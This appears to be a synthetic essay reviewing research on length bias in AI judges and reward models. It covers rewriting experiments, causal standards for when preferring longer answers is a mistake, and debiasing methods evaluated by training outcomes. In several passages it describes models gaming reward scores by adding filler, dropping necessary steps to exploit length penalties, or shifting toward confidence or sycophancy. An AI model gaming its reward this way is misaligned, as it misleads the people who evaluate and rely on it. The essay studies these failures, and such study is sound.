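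A judge that only counted words would pick the longer answer in every truncated and expanded pair. A judge that judged only completeness would also pick the longer answer in the truncated pairs, but in the expanded pairs it would show no preference or slightly favor the shorter answer without filler. Both would be highly accurate on the truncated pairs, so only the expanded pairs can distinguish them.

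| AI judge | Share preferring longer minus share preferring shorter, expanded pairs | The same, with a more elaborate prompt | Accuracy on truncated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% |

Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favored the longer answers in the expanded pairs, though much less than a judge that only counted words, which would score +1. The results for GPT-4o and Claude are closer to those of a judge that rewards completeness. With only 50 pairs, the margin of error could be as large as 0.28, so Claude's −0.12 is weak evidence that it prefers concise answers.

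The more elaborate prompt asked judges to score several criteria and reason step by step, and Soumik combined their verdicts from both orders. With this prompt, all five judges leaned toward the longer answer. The preference for filler therefore depends on both the judge and the prompt, so an evaluator who changes the prompt should repeat the test.

In 16 of the 50 expanded pairs, the "expansion" was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so preferring the longer answer in those pairs meant preferring the original over a condensed version. The instruction also allowed added detail and elaboration, which some readers may have found useful, but nobody collected human verdicts on the expansions.

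### Many ways to make an answer longer

Even a perfect editor would have to decide which words to add. Filler, repetition, a worked example and an extra caveat all make an answer longer, and a judge may like some and dislike others. In Hu and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4, pasting an answer three times lowered its win rate, while asking for more detail raised it.

Suppose a judge deducts 1 point for 50 words of filler and adds 3 points for a 50-word example. A language model that adds filler to 90% of answers and an example to the other 10% will change the average score by 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 3 = −0.6. A model that adds filler to half the answers and an example to the other half will change it by +1. Both models followed an instruction to make the answers longer, but an evaluator would conclude that the judge penalizes length from the first model's rewrites and that it rewards length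 from the second's.

Epidemiologists would say that length is an ill-defined treatment. A causal effect has a single value only if every way of bringing about the treatment has the same effect, or if the researcher specifies which way to use. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that changing the rewriting instruction also changes the feature under study. They cite the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán's *Does water kill?* (2016) for the point that some ambiguity is unavoidable in causal inference. A second rewrite corrects for side effects of the edit, but the ambiguity remains because it comes from the choice of edit.

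This helps explain why studies of AI judges disagree about length. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* includes two tests of verbosity, one of which changes the better answer. The table shows how many more verdicts per 100 changed than would be expected by chance.

| AI judge | Verbosity test | Verbosity test on the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 4 |
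| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 13 |

The newer judges have almost no verbosity bias on the first test, but on the second, three judges from 2026 look more biased than GPT-3.5 Turbo. These counts don't show which way the verdicts moved, so the newer judges may have been penalizing padding rather than rewarding it.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) defined verbosity bias in a third way, based on the difference in length between two answers, and found a bias below 0.011 for every judge it covered. The paper warns against concluding that the problem is solved, because the result may depend on the instructions given to the judges.

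Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by reporting each kind of edit separately. Kim and colleagues could do this because they used filler, redundant phrases and repeated sentences as separate methods, but their 47.43% figure combines them all. Researchers also have to check that each edit changed only what it was meant to change. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), two AI models rate each rewrite from 1 to 10, giving high scores to small edits that change the intended feature and little else. One of them, GPT-5-mini, also wrote the rewrites, so it might overlook its own mistakes. Human readers could compare a sample of the rewrites with the originals and list any facts added or lost.

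## When is a preference for longer answers a mistake?

Suppose a rewriting experiment worked perfectly and showed that 100 extra words raise an AI judge's score by two points. The evaluator would still not know whether the judge had made a mistake. A causal graph can show how the extra words affected the score, for example

length → useful information → verdict

length → impression of effort → verdict

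but nothing in the graph marks either path as legitimate.

*Penalizing Length* (2025), a study of programs that estimate the quality of translations, allows for this in its definition of length bias:

bias at length l = average estimated quality at length l − true quality

A program that scores long translations higher is unbiased if those translations really are better. The study measures true quality by human assessments that follow set guidelines. Open-ended answers can be judged by several standards, which can give different results.

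### Three standards

The most common standard is human preference. By that measure, a judge is mistaken if it favors long answers more, or less, than people do. This standard suits a developer who uses an AI judge as a cheap substitute for users' votes.

A second standard is correctness. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applies it to reward models using school mathematics questions, because their answers can be shortened or lengthened and stay correct. Its stated target is only that length should make no difference between equally correct answers. One older type of reward model rewarded verbosity, while some of the best recent ones penalized it, and both are mistakes by this standard. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) includes a harder test, in which the judge must prefer a bare correct answer to a long, well-organized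 argument for a wrong one.

The third standard is the reader's interest in brevity. Even true and relevant sentences take time to read. Few tests apply this standard directly. Soumik's test with filler comes close, but it accepts a tie, while a reader in a hurry would want the shorter answer to win.

Suppose a cook at the stove asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. One answer is "Six minutes." Another gives the same time, then adds 200 words on egg size, altitude and peeling. Most people comparing the two at a desk might choose the longer one. Both are correct, so they tie under the correctness standard, but the cook is better off with the short one. If the long answer also contained a false claim that most readers didn't notice, the correctness standard would favor the short answer too, but the human votes would stay the same.

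### Permissible paths

Researchers who study discrimination have a similar problem. Race can be connected to an algorithm's prediction through several paths, and the law does not treat them all alike. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) explains that US law may let an employer use a criterion correlated with race if it is relevant to the job, under what lawyers call business necessity.

Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, turn this into a rule with two parts:

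- Along a forbidden path, race must have no effect on the prediction.
- Along a permitted path, race must have the same effect on the prediction as it has on the real outcome.

Predictions must be unrelated to race if every path is forbidden, and should reflect all the differences in the real outcome if every path is permitted. The method takes the set of permitted paths as an input, and Plečko and Bareinboim say that social consensus and law usually determine it.

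They apply the rule to data on software that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict whether people would reoffend within two years. They first imagine a court that permits only differences associated with age and sex. The software fails, partly because race has an indirect effect of 7.7 percentage points on its predictions through criminal record and type of charge. In a later paper, *Mind the Gap*, Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) use the same graph and data but imagine a court that also permits this path, and they find no worrying violation along it.

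The rule can be adapted to length. In the following invented example, the numbers are the effects of adding 100 words to an answer.

| Path | AI judge's score | People's scores | Benefit to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful information | +6 | +4 | +4 |
| Impression of effort | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Time spent reading | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | +8 | +6 | +3 |

The size of the judge's error depends on the evaluator's standard. An evaluator who removes the whole effect of length subtracts all 8 points as error, so the answer gets no credit for a real benefit of 3. One who matches the judge to people keeps 6 points and counts 2 as error, but 2 of the points kept are for an impression of effort that helps nobody. One who permits only the effects on the reader's benefit keeps 3 points and counts 5 as error. The judge also gives too much credit along a permitted path, since it awards 6 points for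 information worth 4.

The comparison with fairness is limited because evaluators rarely learn whether an answer helped its reader, whereas courts can find out who was arrested again. Evaluators usually have only people's votes, which may depend on impressions. Real outcomes can be a doubtful standard in fairness research too. In the Florida data, race also had an indirect effect of about 5 points on recorded reoffending, which Plečko and Bareinboim interpret as a bias in the world as it is.

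### Lawyers and longer documents

Even experts' preferences can be hard to assess. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recruited 51 lawyers to evaluate legal work written by Claude Opus 4.6. For each of 30 tasks, the model wrote documents meant to be excellent, good or intermediate. Its instructions set the level for six traits, including analytical depth, completeness and precision.

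The longer document was the intended better one in 99.3% of the pairs that lawyers compared, so always choosing the longer document would have been right almost every time. The lawyers chose the intended better document 66.9% of the time, so they weren't judging by length alone. They also weren't noticeably more likely to choose the longer document when the difference in length was larger.

The researchers then reversed the lengths. They kept each excellent document and had the model write a new version of the weaker one, aiming to make it longer than the excellent one by the same number of words it had been shorter. For example, if the excellent document had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the new target was 1,300. Twelve of the lawyers returned to judge 300 of these pairs.

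| Comparison | Judgments | Excellent document preferred, original lengths | Excellent document preferred, lengths reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

To divide the original preference into two parts, Yang and colleagues assume that being longer helped the excellent document as much as being shorter later hurt it, and that nothing else changed. With L for the part associated with length and Q for the remainder, in percentage points,

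70.3 = 50 + Q + L

43.7 = 50 + Q − L

which gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. About 66% of the excellent documents' original advantage over an even split is therefore associated with length. The estimate is imprecise, since the 95% interval for the remaining share runs from 6% to 57%.

Yang and colleagues say that this does not isolate length bias, because longer documents may contain more useful analysis and writing a new version to a word target may change its quality in other ways. The first possibility is serious because excellent documents were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones, so a typical intermediate document had to triple in length. If this made the new versions better, Q was not the same in both equations. The win rates would be exactly the same in the extreme case where length itself has no effect and Q falls from 20.3 to −6.3 because the lawyers correctly recognized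 that the new versions were better.

Whether the lawyers made a mistake also depends on the standard. They were right both times if their preferences define quality, but wrong more often than right after the reversal if the intended ranking defines it. That ranking may not hold after the reversal, though, because it comes from the instructions for the original documents, and a model told to do intermediate work may do better when it also has to write three times as much. Yang and colleagues suggest that length and quality may be inherently linked in law, where good work often deals with unusual cases and fine distinctions.

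The benchmark also includes expert-written scoring rules, which deduct points for irrelevant material, invented facts and other faults. When GPT-5.4 applied these rules, the better documents earned more points for their content, but deductions offset the gain. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4's scores matched the intended ranking much better. The deductions partly apply the brevity standard, and here they conflicted with the intended ranking. However, they also cover faults other than unnecessary length, and removing them made little difference to the lawyers' own scores.

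### Judges measured against people

Many studies measure a judge's length bias by how far its choices depart from an even split between longer and shorter answers. People would usually show a bias by this measure too. Zarei and colleagues, for example, cite earlier research in which people rated longer summaries as better.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compares AI judges with people on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For each pair, an annotator chose the better answer or called a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve AI judges did the same. With ties counted as half, the judges favored the longer answer 64.9% of the time and people did so 60.2% of the time. The judges' rate is 14.9 points above an even split but only 4.7 points above the human rate.

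| AI judge | Preference for longer answers, compared with people's | Verdicts that match people's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +11.3 points | 46.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +9.9 points | 58.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.8 points | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.9 points | 31.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | −2.0 points | 25.7% |

Ten of the twelve judges favored longer answers more than people did. The two exceptions, Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-4-mini, were poor judges that often failed to give a usable verdict. In 46% of cases, Qwen2.5 7B chose whichever answer came first, even when the order was swapped. A judge that chooses by position picks each answer once across the two orders, so its measured preference for length moves toward 50%. An average preference close to people's is therefore weak evidence that a judge agrees with them about particular answers.

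The choice of standard also changes which language looks worst. In Hindi, the judges favored longer answers 74.2% of the time, more than in any other language. But people did so 77.0% of the time, so by the human standard the judges favored longer Hindi answers slightly too rarely. In English, the judges favored longer answers only 61.4% of the time, but that was 7.5 points more than people did.

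On overall quality, the judges matched people almost exactly when the two answers differed in length by less than 25%. When one answer was at least twice as long, the judges' preference for it was 9.1 points stronger. Mikhailov and colleagues caution that this difference does not isolate an effect of verbosity, because length and content vary together. The judges may value thoroughness more than people do.

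The judges called far fewer ties than people did, which complicates the comparison. Suppose people call a tie on half of all pairs and prefer the longer answer in 70% of the rest. If each tie counts as half, their score is 0.25 + 0.35 = 60%. A judge with the same 70% preference that never calls a tie scores 70%, so it seems to have a bias of 10 points relative to people. In PRIMEAPE, when people called a tie and a judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

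Plecko and Bareinboim describe the same problem in hiring. Suppose an employer used to hire 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants, and now uses a program that accepts anyone whose predicted chance of being hired is at least 50%. If sex is the program's only input, it accepts every man and no women. They argue that even when a causal path is permitted, regulators should decide separately whether a decision rule may amplify the difference that path carries. Similarly, a judge that finds longer answers very slightly better may pick the longer answer nearly every time if it has to name a winner. Averaging the judge's probabilities, as AlpacaEval does, avoids much of this amplification.

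*MTalk-Bench* (2025), which tests systems that hold spoken conversations, also found a stronger preference for longer responses among AI judges (17.3%) than among people (12.9%). Neither benchmark can show that people have the right preference. In PRIMEAPE, only one annotator labeled each pair, although another person reviewed the labels. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of judges that favor their own answers, notes that human scores may not perfectly measure the intended quality, and that AI judges may sometimes be more accurate. But replacing the human scores with AI scores would be circular, because it would mean using AI judges to check AI judges.

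### When information misleads

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* shows that a judge can give too much weight to information, which has so far seemed the most legitimate reason to prefer a longer answer. In one example, the question asks for the name of a park in a photograph. One answer says that the name isn't visible. The other gives a name and claims that it is inscribed on a bench. Human annotators chose the first answer, while the AI judge chose the second. When the researchers asked the same model the question directly, it correctly answered that the image does not show the name.

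The paper defines informativeness bias as a judge's accuracy when the better answer is the more informative one, minus its accuracy when the better answer is the less informative one. On the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, GPT-4o scored 85.3% and 26.3%, a gap of 59 points. Removing the images lowered its overall accuracy by only one point.

Comparing answers of similar length reduced the gap only to 44.6 points for GPT-4o, and from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An evaluator who controlled only for length would therefore miss most of this problem. GPT-4o also judged which answers were more informative, so its own preferences may have exaggerated its gap, but they are less likely to explain Gemini's.

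Information mass, the measure that Hu and colleagues use, measures how much information an answer contains, not whether it is true. An invented park name would add to it just as a real one would. If a reader benefits only from true information, the path from information to verdict should be permitted only to the extent that the information is accurate.

Telling a judge to give accuracy more weight can cause the opposite mistake. The researchers tried two remedies. In the first, the judge wrote its own answer to the question and used it as a reference. In the second, which they call BIRCH, the judge corrected the errors in both candidate answers, merged the corrected answers and used the result as the reference.

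| GPT-4o as judge | Accuracy when the better answer is more informative | Accuracy when the better answer is less informative | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reference | 85.3% | 26.3% | 66.5% |
| Its own answer as reference | 80.7% | 31.8% | 65.1% |
| Corrected and merged answers as reference | 90.1% | 45.3% | 75.8% |

The first remedy reduced the bias but lowered overall accuracy, because the judge began to reject true details that its own answer had left out. In one case, it rejected an answer for correctly describing the position of a sign. BIRCH kept such details in the reference and did better on both kinds of pair, but when the better answer was less informative, the judge still chose the worse one more than half the time.

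### How much of the effect to remove

Some researchers would remove the entire effect of length, and their best argument is that length is easy to exploit. Dubois and colleagues showed that a developer can raise a model's win rate just by asking it for more detail. Scoring rules don't necessarily prevent this. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study of training with such rules, in which 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that reward an answer for including something. Answers that met more of these criteria tended to be longer than other answers to the same prompt.

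Some preferences for length are also hard to defend by any standard. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* describes an earlier experiment on medical answers in which long responses still got high scores after researchers paired them with unrelated questions. Such responses are neither useful nor correct.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that correcting reward models for length did not harm the reasoning or knowledge of the language models trained with them. The paper's own reward model had the lowest correlation with length of all the methods tested, but that correlation was still 0.468. The result therefore supports reducing the effect of length, but does not show that developers should remove it entirely.

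Longer answers are sometimes better, and a judge whose preference for length has been completely removed will undervalue them. *One Bias After Another* cites earlier findings that methods for correcting length bias often go too far and harm later performance. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that reasoning models can exploit a constant length penalty, causing their reasoning to collapse. A model that learns to leave out necessary steps is gaming its score as much as one that adds filler.

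A strict correction for length is most justified when developers train their models to do well on a public leaderboard. Any credit for length then encourages them to add words, so it may be worth undervaluing some thorough answers to prevent this. A hospital choosing between two existing medical models has less reason to worry about gaming and more to lose by penalizing a complete answer. It would need to know whether doctors find the extra material accurate and useful. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that AI judges strongly favor longer medical answers, but its review by physicians was still incomplete, so it was unclear how much of that preference was justified.

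## Can fixed test data show that a length bias has been removed?

Developers usually check a length correction on a fixed set of answers, for example by testing whether the corrected scores still rise with length. But they often then use those scores to train a language model. During training, the model generates many answers and shifts toward the ones that score well, so it may soon write answers that are rare in the data used for the correction.

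Developers usually limit this shift by penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point. In the ideal case, the result of training is

P(answer after training) ∝ P(answer before training) × exp(score / β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.5, a one-point lead in score makes an answer about 7.4 times as likely, relative to its rival, as it was before. The outcome therefore depends both on the scores and on what the starting model tends to write. Test answers written by other models contain information only about the scores.

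### What the correction removes

*Reward Bias Substitution* works out the consequences for a simple kind of correction. It starts with a list of measurable features, such as length, expressed confidence and agreement with the user. The score's linear reliance on these features is the set of coefficients in the linear regression that best predicts the score from all of them on the test data. If g is the coefficient for length, the correction is

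corrected score = score − g × length

On the same test data, the corrected score has a length coefficient of exactly zero, and the other coefficients stay the same. The corrected score is therefore guaranteed to pass a test for length bias on these data.

This removes an association, which may differ from what length itself contributes. Like the length coefficient in AlpacaEval's regression, g includes the value of any useful content that comes with length and isn't on the list. Removing only length's own contribution would require its controlled direct effect. According to the paper, identifying this effect requires interventions or strong assumptions that preference data can't justify.

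The coefficient also depends on the test data. If a reward model's scores rise with length up to 300 words and then fall, g is positive on short test answers and negative on long ones. In one of the paper's simulations, changing the average of the targeted feature in the test data moved its coefficient from 1.0 to −1.4. Correcting with the first coefficient made the trained model worse, and correcting with the second made it better.

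### What can happen after training

To classify a correction, the researchers compare a model trained on the original score with one trained on the corrected score. They look at the change in true reward and at changes in spurious features other than the one they corrected. (A spurious feature, as before, has no direct arrow to the true reward. They treat any feature that a developer sets out to remove as spurious.)

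| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The paper uses "bias substitution" to mean the two outcomes in which another spurious feature changes and true reward doesn't improve. Overcorrection can happen because the developer subtracted too much, or because the feature was partly useful. Trying weaker corrections helps tell these two causes apart. If one of them gives a higher true reward than no correction, the developer probably just subtracted too much.

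### Why the test scores can be identical

The researchers prove that no score computed on a fixed test distribution can reliably distinguish success, substitution and overcorrection. The theorem covers ranking accuracy, correlations with length and every other statistic of the test answers, even if the true reward of every test answer is known.

The following example is adapted from their proof. A reward model adds up three features, each with a standard deviation of 1:

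score = length + confidence + accuracy

Users care only about accuracy. The correction removes length from the score, leaving confidence + accuracy. If the features are normally distributed and β = 1, rewarding length shifts the average of every other feature by its correlation with length in the starting model's answers. The correction removes that shift.

| Starting model | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Effect of the correction on confidence | Effect of the correction on accuracy | Outcome |
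|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Model C's longer answers tend to sound less confident, perhaps because caveats take up words. Rewarding length therefore held its confidence down, and the correction lets it rise. The reward model, the correction and the test answers are the same in all four rows, so the test scores are too. Knowing the accuracy of each test answer doesn't help, because the outcomes differ only because features correlate differently in each starting model's answers. If both correlations were zero, the correction would have no effect on confidence or accuracy, and the test scores would not change.

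The proof requires test answers from a source other than the starting model. If the starting model wrote the answers, a developer who knows β can estimate the result of training by reweighting them with the formula for that result. The estimate becomes unreliable when the trained model favors answers that the starting model rarely writes.

The theorem also shows only that such cases exist, not how common they are. The definition of substitution is broad, because it counts any change in another spurious feature, even a welcome one. In the paper's own version of the proof, length is positively correlated with the second feature, and the correction lowers that feature's average from 1.5 to 1, so the trained model exploits it less. This still counts as substitution in the paper, because true reward falls.

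Yang and colleagues' results show how little a fixed test can reveal in practice. They compared a standard reward model, two earlier methods (GoalRM and InfoRM), and their own method, CausalRM. The figures are averages over five mathematics benchmarks that differ from the training data.

| Reward model | Accuracy on fixed pairs of answers | Accuracy of the language model trained with it |
|---|---|---|
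| Standard | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 82.2% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 82.5% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 85.6% | 89.6% |

The first three reward models score within a point of each other on fixed pairs, but the language models trained with them differ by almost 39 points. The model trained with InfoRM often left out the final answer in the required format, so worse mathematics may not explain all of its lower score. Either way, its reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs did not predict that lower score.

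Rankings also omit the size of the scores. Doubling every score leaves all the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving β, so the model moves further from its starting point. Removing length usually changes the spread of the scores, which a developer who checks only rankings won't notice.

### A length penalty in training

*Reward Bias Substitution* also reports a training experiment that tests whether substitution happens. The training started from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which has 3 billion parameters, and used a reward model with 8 billion. The penalty subtracted from each score was 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens of the answer, and the training was repeated with four random seeds for each penalty.

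| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance of expressing more confidence in a correct answer than in a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, did not change. Training without a penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the starting model's levels. Because the researchers set the penalty themselves and changed nothing else, this is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage.

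The result is weaker evidence for the paper's explanation, that training pressure moved from length to confidence. The drop in accuracy is much larger than the rise in confidence, and shortening could have caused it if the model left out working that had helped it reach the right answer. Confidence could also rise because the model dropped caveats to save tokens, whether or not the reward model gives confident answers higher scores. Repeating the experiment with a reward model whose scores don't depend on confidence would help separate these explanations.

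The researchers also chose the penalty strengths instead of estimating them from test data. The experiment therefore shows that a length penalty can do harm, but not that a fixed test would have missed the harm.

### Corrections that pass the test

A second experiment addressed this by retesting two published corrections on five reward models. A language model wrote several answers to each prompt, and the corrected reward model picked the one it scored highest. This optimizes the score less strongly than training does, but it also favors unusual answers.

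One of the corrections fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. Across all the AlpacaEval answers, it cut the average magnitude of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four most advanced reward models ended up with negative correlations, three of them larger in magnitude than before the correction. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, all five reward models ended up with positive correlations.

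The prompt confounds the overall correlation, but only differences between answers to the same prompt affect which one the reward model picks.

With one correction, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell for two reward models and rose for two others, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points for one reward model. The other correction, from *One Bias After Another*, improved results for four of the five reward models. Fixed tests can therefore miss real failures, though these corrections did not usually fail.

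The researchers then surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward models and similar training methods. In five of them, including the two the researchers had retested, true reward fell in at least one setting. Another 12 evaluated answers produced by optimizing the corrected score and found an improvement, but did not report the effect on a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining 13 did not measure the change in true reward on such answers. None of the 30 reported enough to establish success as the paper defines it. Win rates like those of Kim and colleagues' trained models help show whether answers improved, but not whether another bias grew.

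As a remedy, the researchers propose using the corrected score in a short training run, or to pick the best of several answers, and then measuring the resulting answers. They recommend reporting at least length, expressed confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), along with correctness, for two or more starting models from different families. In their second theorem, they prove that measuring true reward and every listed spurious feature in this way is enough to identify the outcome. This is almost true by definition, because the same measurements define the outcome. Measuring true reward is hard on open-ended requests, where the choice of standard matters. A good result also gives no information about features that nobody measured.

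Correlations in existing answers can suggest which features to include, but they don't reliably predict the effects of training. The researchers examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. Sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment, although this correlation suggests that a length penalty might increase it.

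### Causal corrections

Some recent corrections use causal ideas to decide what to remove, and their developers report good results. CausalRM compresses a reward model's internal representation of an answer into 128 "causal" numbers and 512 "non-causal" ones. The score depends only on the causal numbers. A second network learns to predict people's preferences from the non-causal numbers, and training adjusts those numbers to make it fail. A third network learns to rebuild the original representation from both sets, which discourages the reward model from discarding information.

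To test for length bias, Yang and colleagues grouped correct solutions to mathematics problems by length and compared the average score of each group. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.12 for ODIN and 0.09 for the method of Wang and colleagues. This is impressive because the other two methods need to know in advance that length is the problem. In another test, they replaced a solution's correct final answer with a wrong one and left the rest unchanged. CausalRM's score fell in 86.1% of cases and the standard reward model's in 65.0%.

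CausalRM learns what counts as causal from the preferences. If labelers like long answers for their own sake, length helps to predict their choices, and nothing in the training objective keeps it out of the causal numbers. Yang and colleagues prove that the true causal factors can be recovered if the data come from several environments that differ only in their spurious features, and if the representation stays the same across those environments. The training objective has no term that enforces the second condition.

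CausalRM meets part of the proposed standard. Models trained with it are more accurate on mathematics than those trained with the standard reward model, and this accuracy directly measures true reward on the models' own answers. That rules out overcorrection and harmful substitution on those benchmarks. But the tests for length and sycophancy use fixed answers, so they can't distinguish success from contaminated success.

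*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on theory. It assumes that hidden factors generate each text, and that only some of them depend on a known spurious feature. If the feature varies enough, the independent factors can be recovered as a group, though not individually. The paper's method, CARD, trains a network to compress and rebuild texts while keeping one part of its representation independent of the feature, then trains a reward model on that part alone.

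The researchers tested CARD on sycophancy by adding "Yes, you are right." mostly to preferred answers in the training data and varying how often it appeared in the test data. CARD's worst accuracy across the test sets was 63%, against 47% for an ordinary reward model. In a similar test, where the topic of a product review predicted its sentiment in the training data, the figures were 60% and 31%. Varying the test data is more demanding than using a single test set, but the researchers chose the variations themselves. They also did not train a language model on the corrected scores, so the results don't meet the standard.

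Ng and colleagues did not test length either. Requiring independence from length could discard useful content, a risk their method shares with Wang and colleagues' penalty. They also have a theorem for cases where nobody knows the spurious feature, which uses differences between labelers to find the factors the labelers share. It assumes that no spurious factor influences every labeler. If every labeler somewhat prefers longer responses, the method would treat length as part of what people really want.

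Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edit a finished reward model instead of training a new one. They look for neurons whose activity correlates with any of five features: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and overlap with the prompt's wording. When the reward model scores an answer, they set these neurons to their median values. They edit 1.7% of the neurons in one reward model and less than 0.1% in another.

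They describe the resulting difference between two answers' scores as a controlled direct effect, with the neurons as the mediator. This is fair, because anyone can set a neuron to a chosen value and rerun the model, which avoids the usual identification problems. But they chose the neurons by correlation. A neuron that tracks length may also carry information about content, and holding it constant would remove the effect of both.

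They used a reward model with 2 billion parameters to label the training data for a Llama 3 model. Editing the reward model raised the Llama 3 model's length-controlled win rate from 37.5% to 41.9%. A reward model with 70 billion parameters gave 40.6%. They also come closest to the proposed standard, because they trained models from two families and measured all five features in answers from one of them, Gemma 2. The table shows three of the features for the smaller reward model.

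| Training of Gemma 2 | Average length (characters) | Exclamation marks per answer | Bold markers per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1,323 | 0.42 | 14.8 |
| Uncorrected reward model | 1,538 | 0.50 | 21.2 |
| Fixed length penalty | 1,194 | 0.66 | 18.3 |
| Length curve subtracted | 1,446 | 0.62 | 20.0 |
| Neurons edited | 1,511 | 0.49 | 20.1 |

The two corrections that targeted only length shortened answers but increased the number of exclamation marks, as we would expect from substitution. The evidence is weak, since the table gives no margins of error and neither correction increased exclamation marks with the second reward model. Editing neurons avoided the increase, but it shortened answers by less than 2%, so it may have avoided side effects either because it was precise or because it did very little.

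Shinoda and colleagues tested truthfulness, but not expressed confidence or sycophancy. Truthfulness improved in three of four settings, by 0.3 to 1 percentage point. But their measure uses the probabilities a model assigns to answers supplied by the test, not answers the model writes itself. In the experiment with the length penalty, multiple-choice accuracy held steady while open-ended accuracy fell by 15 points, so a test with supplied answers could miss similar damage here.
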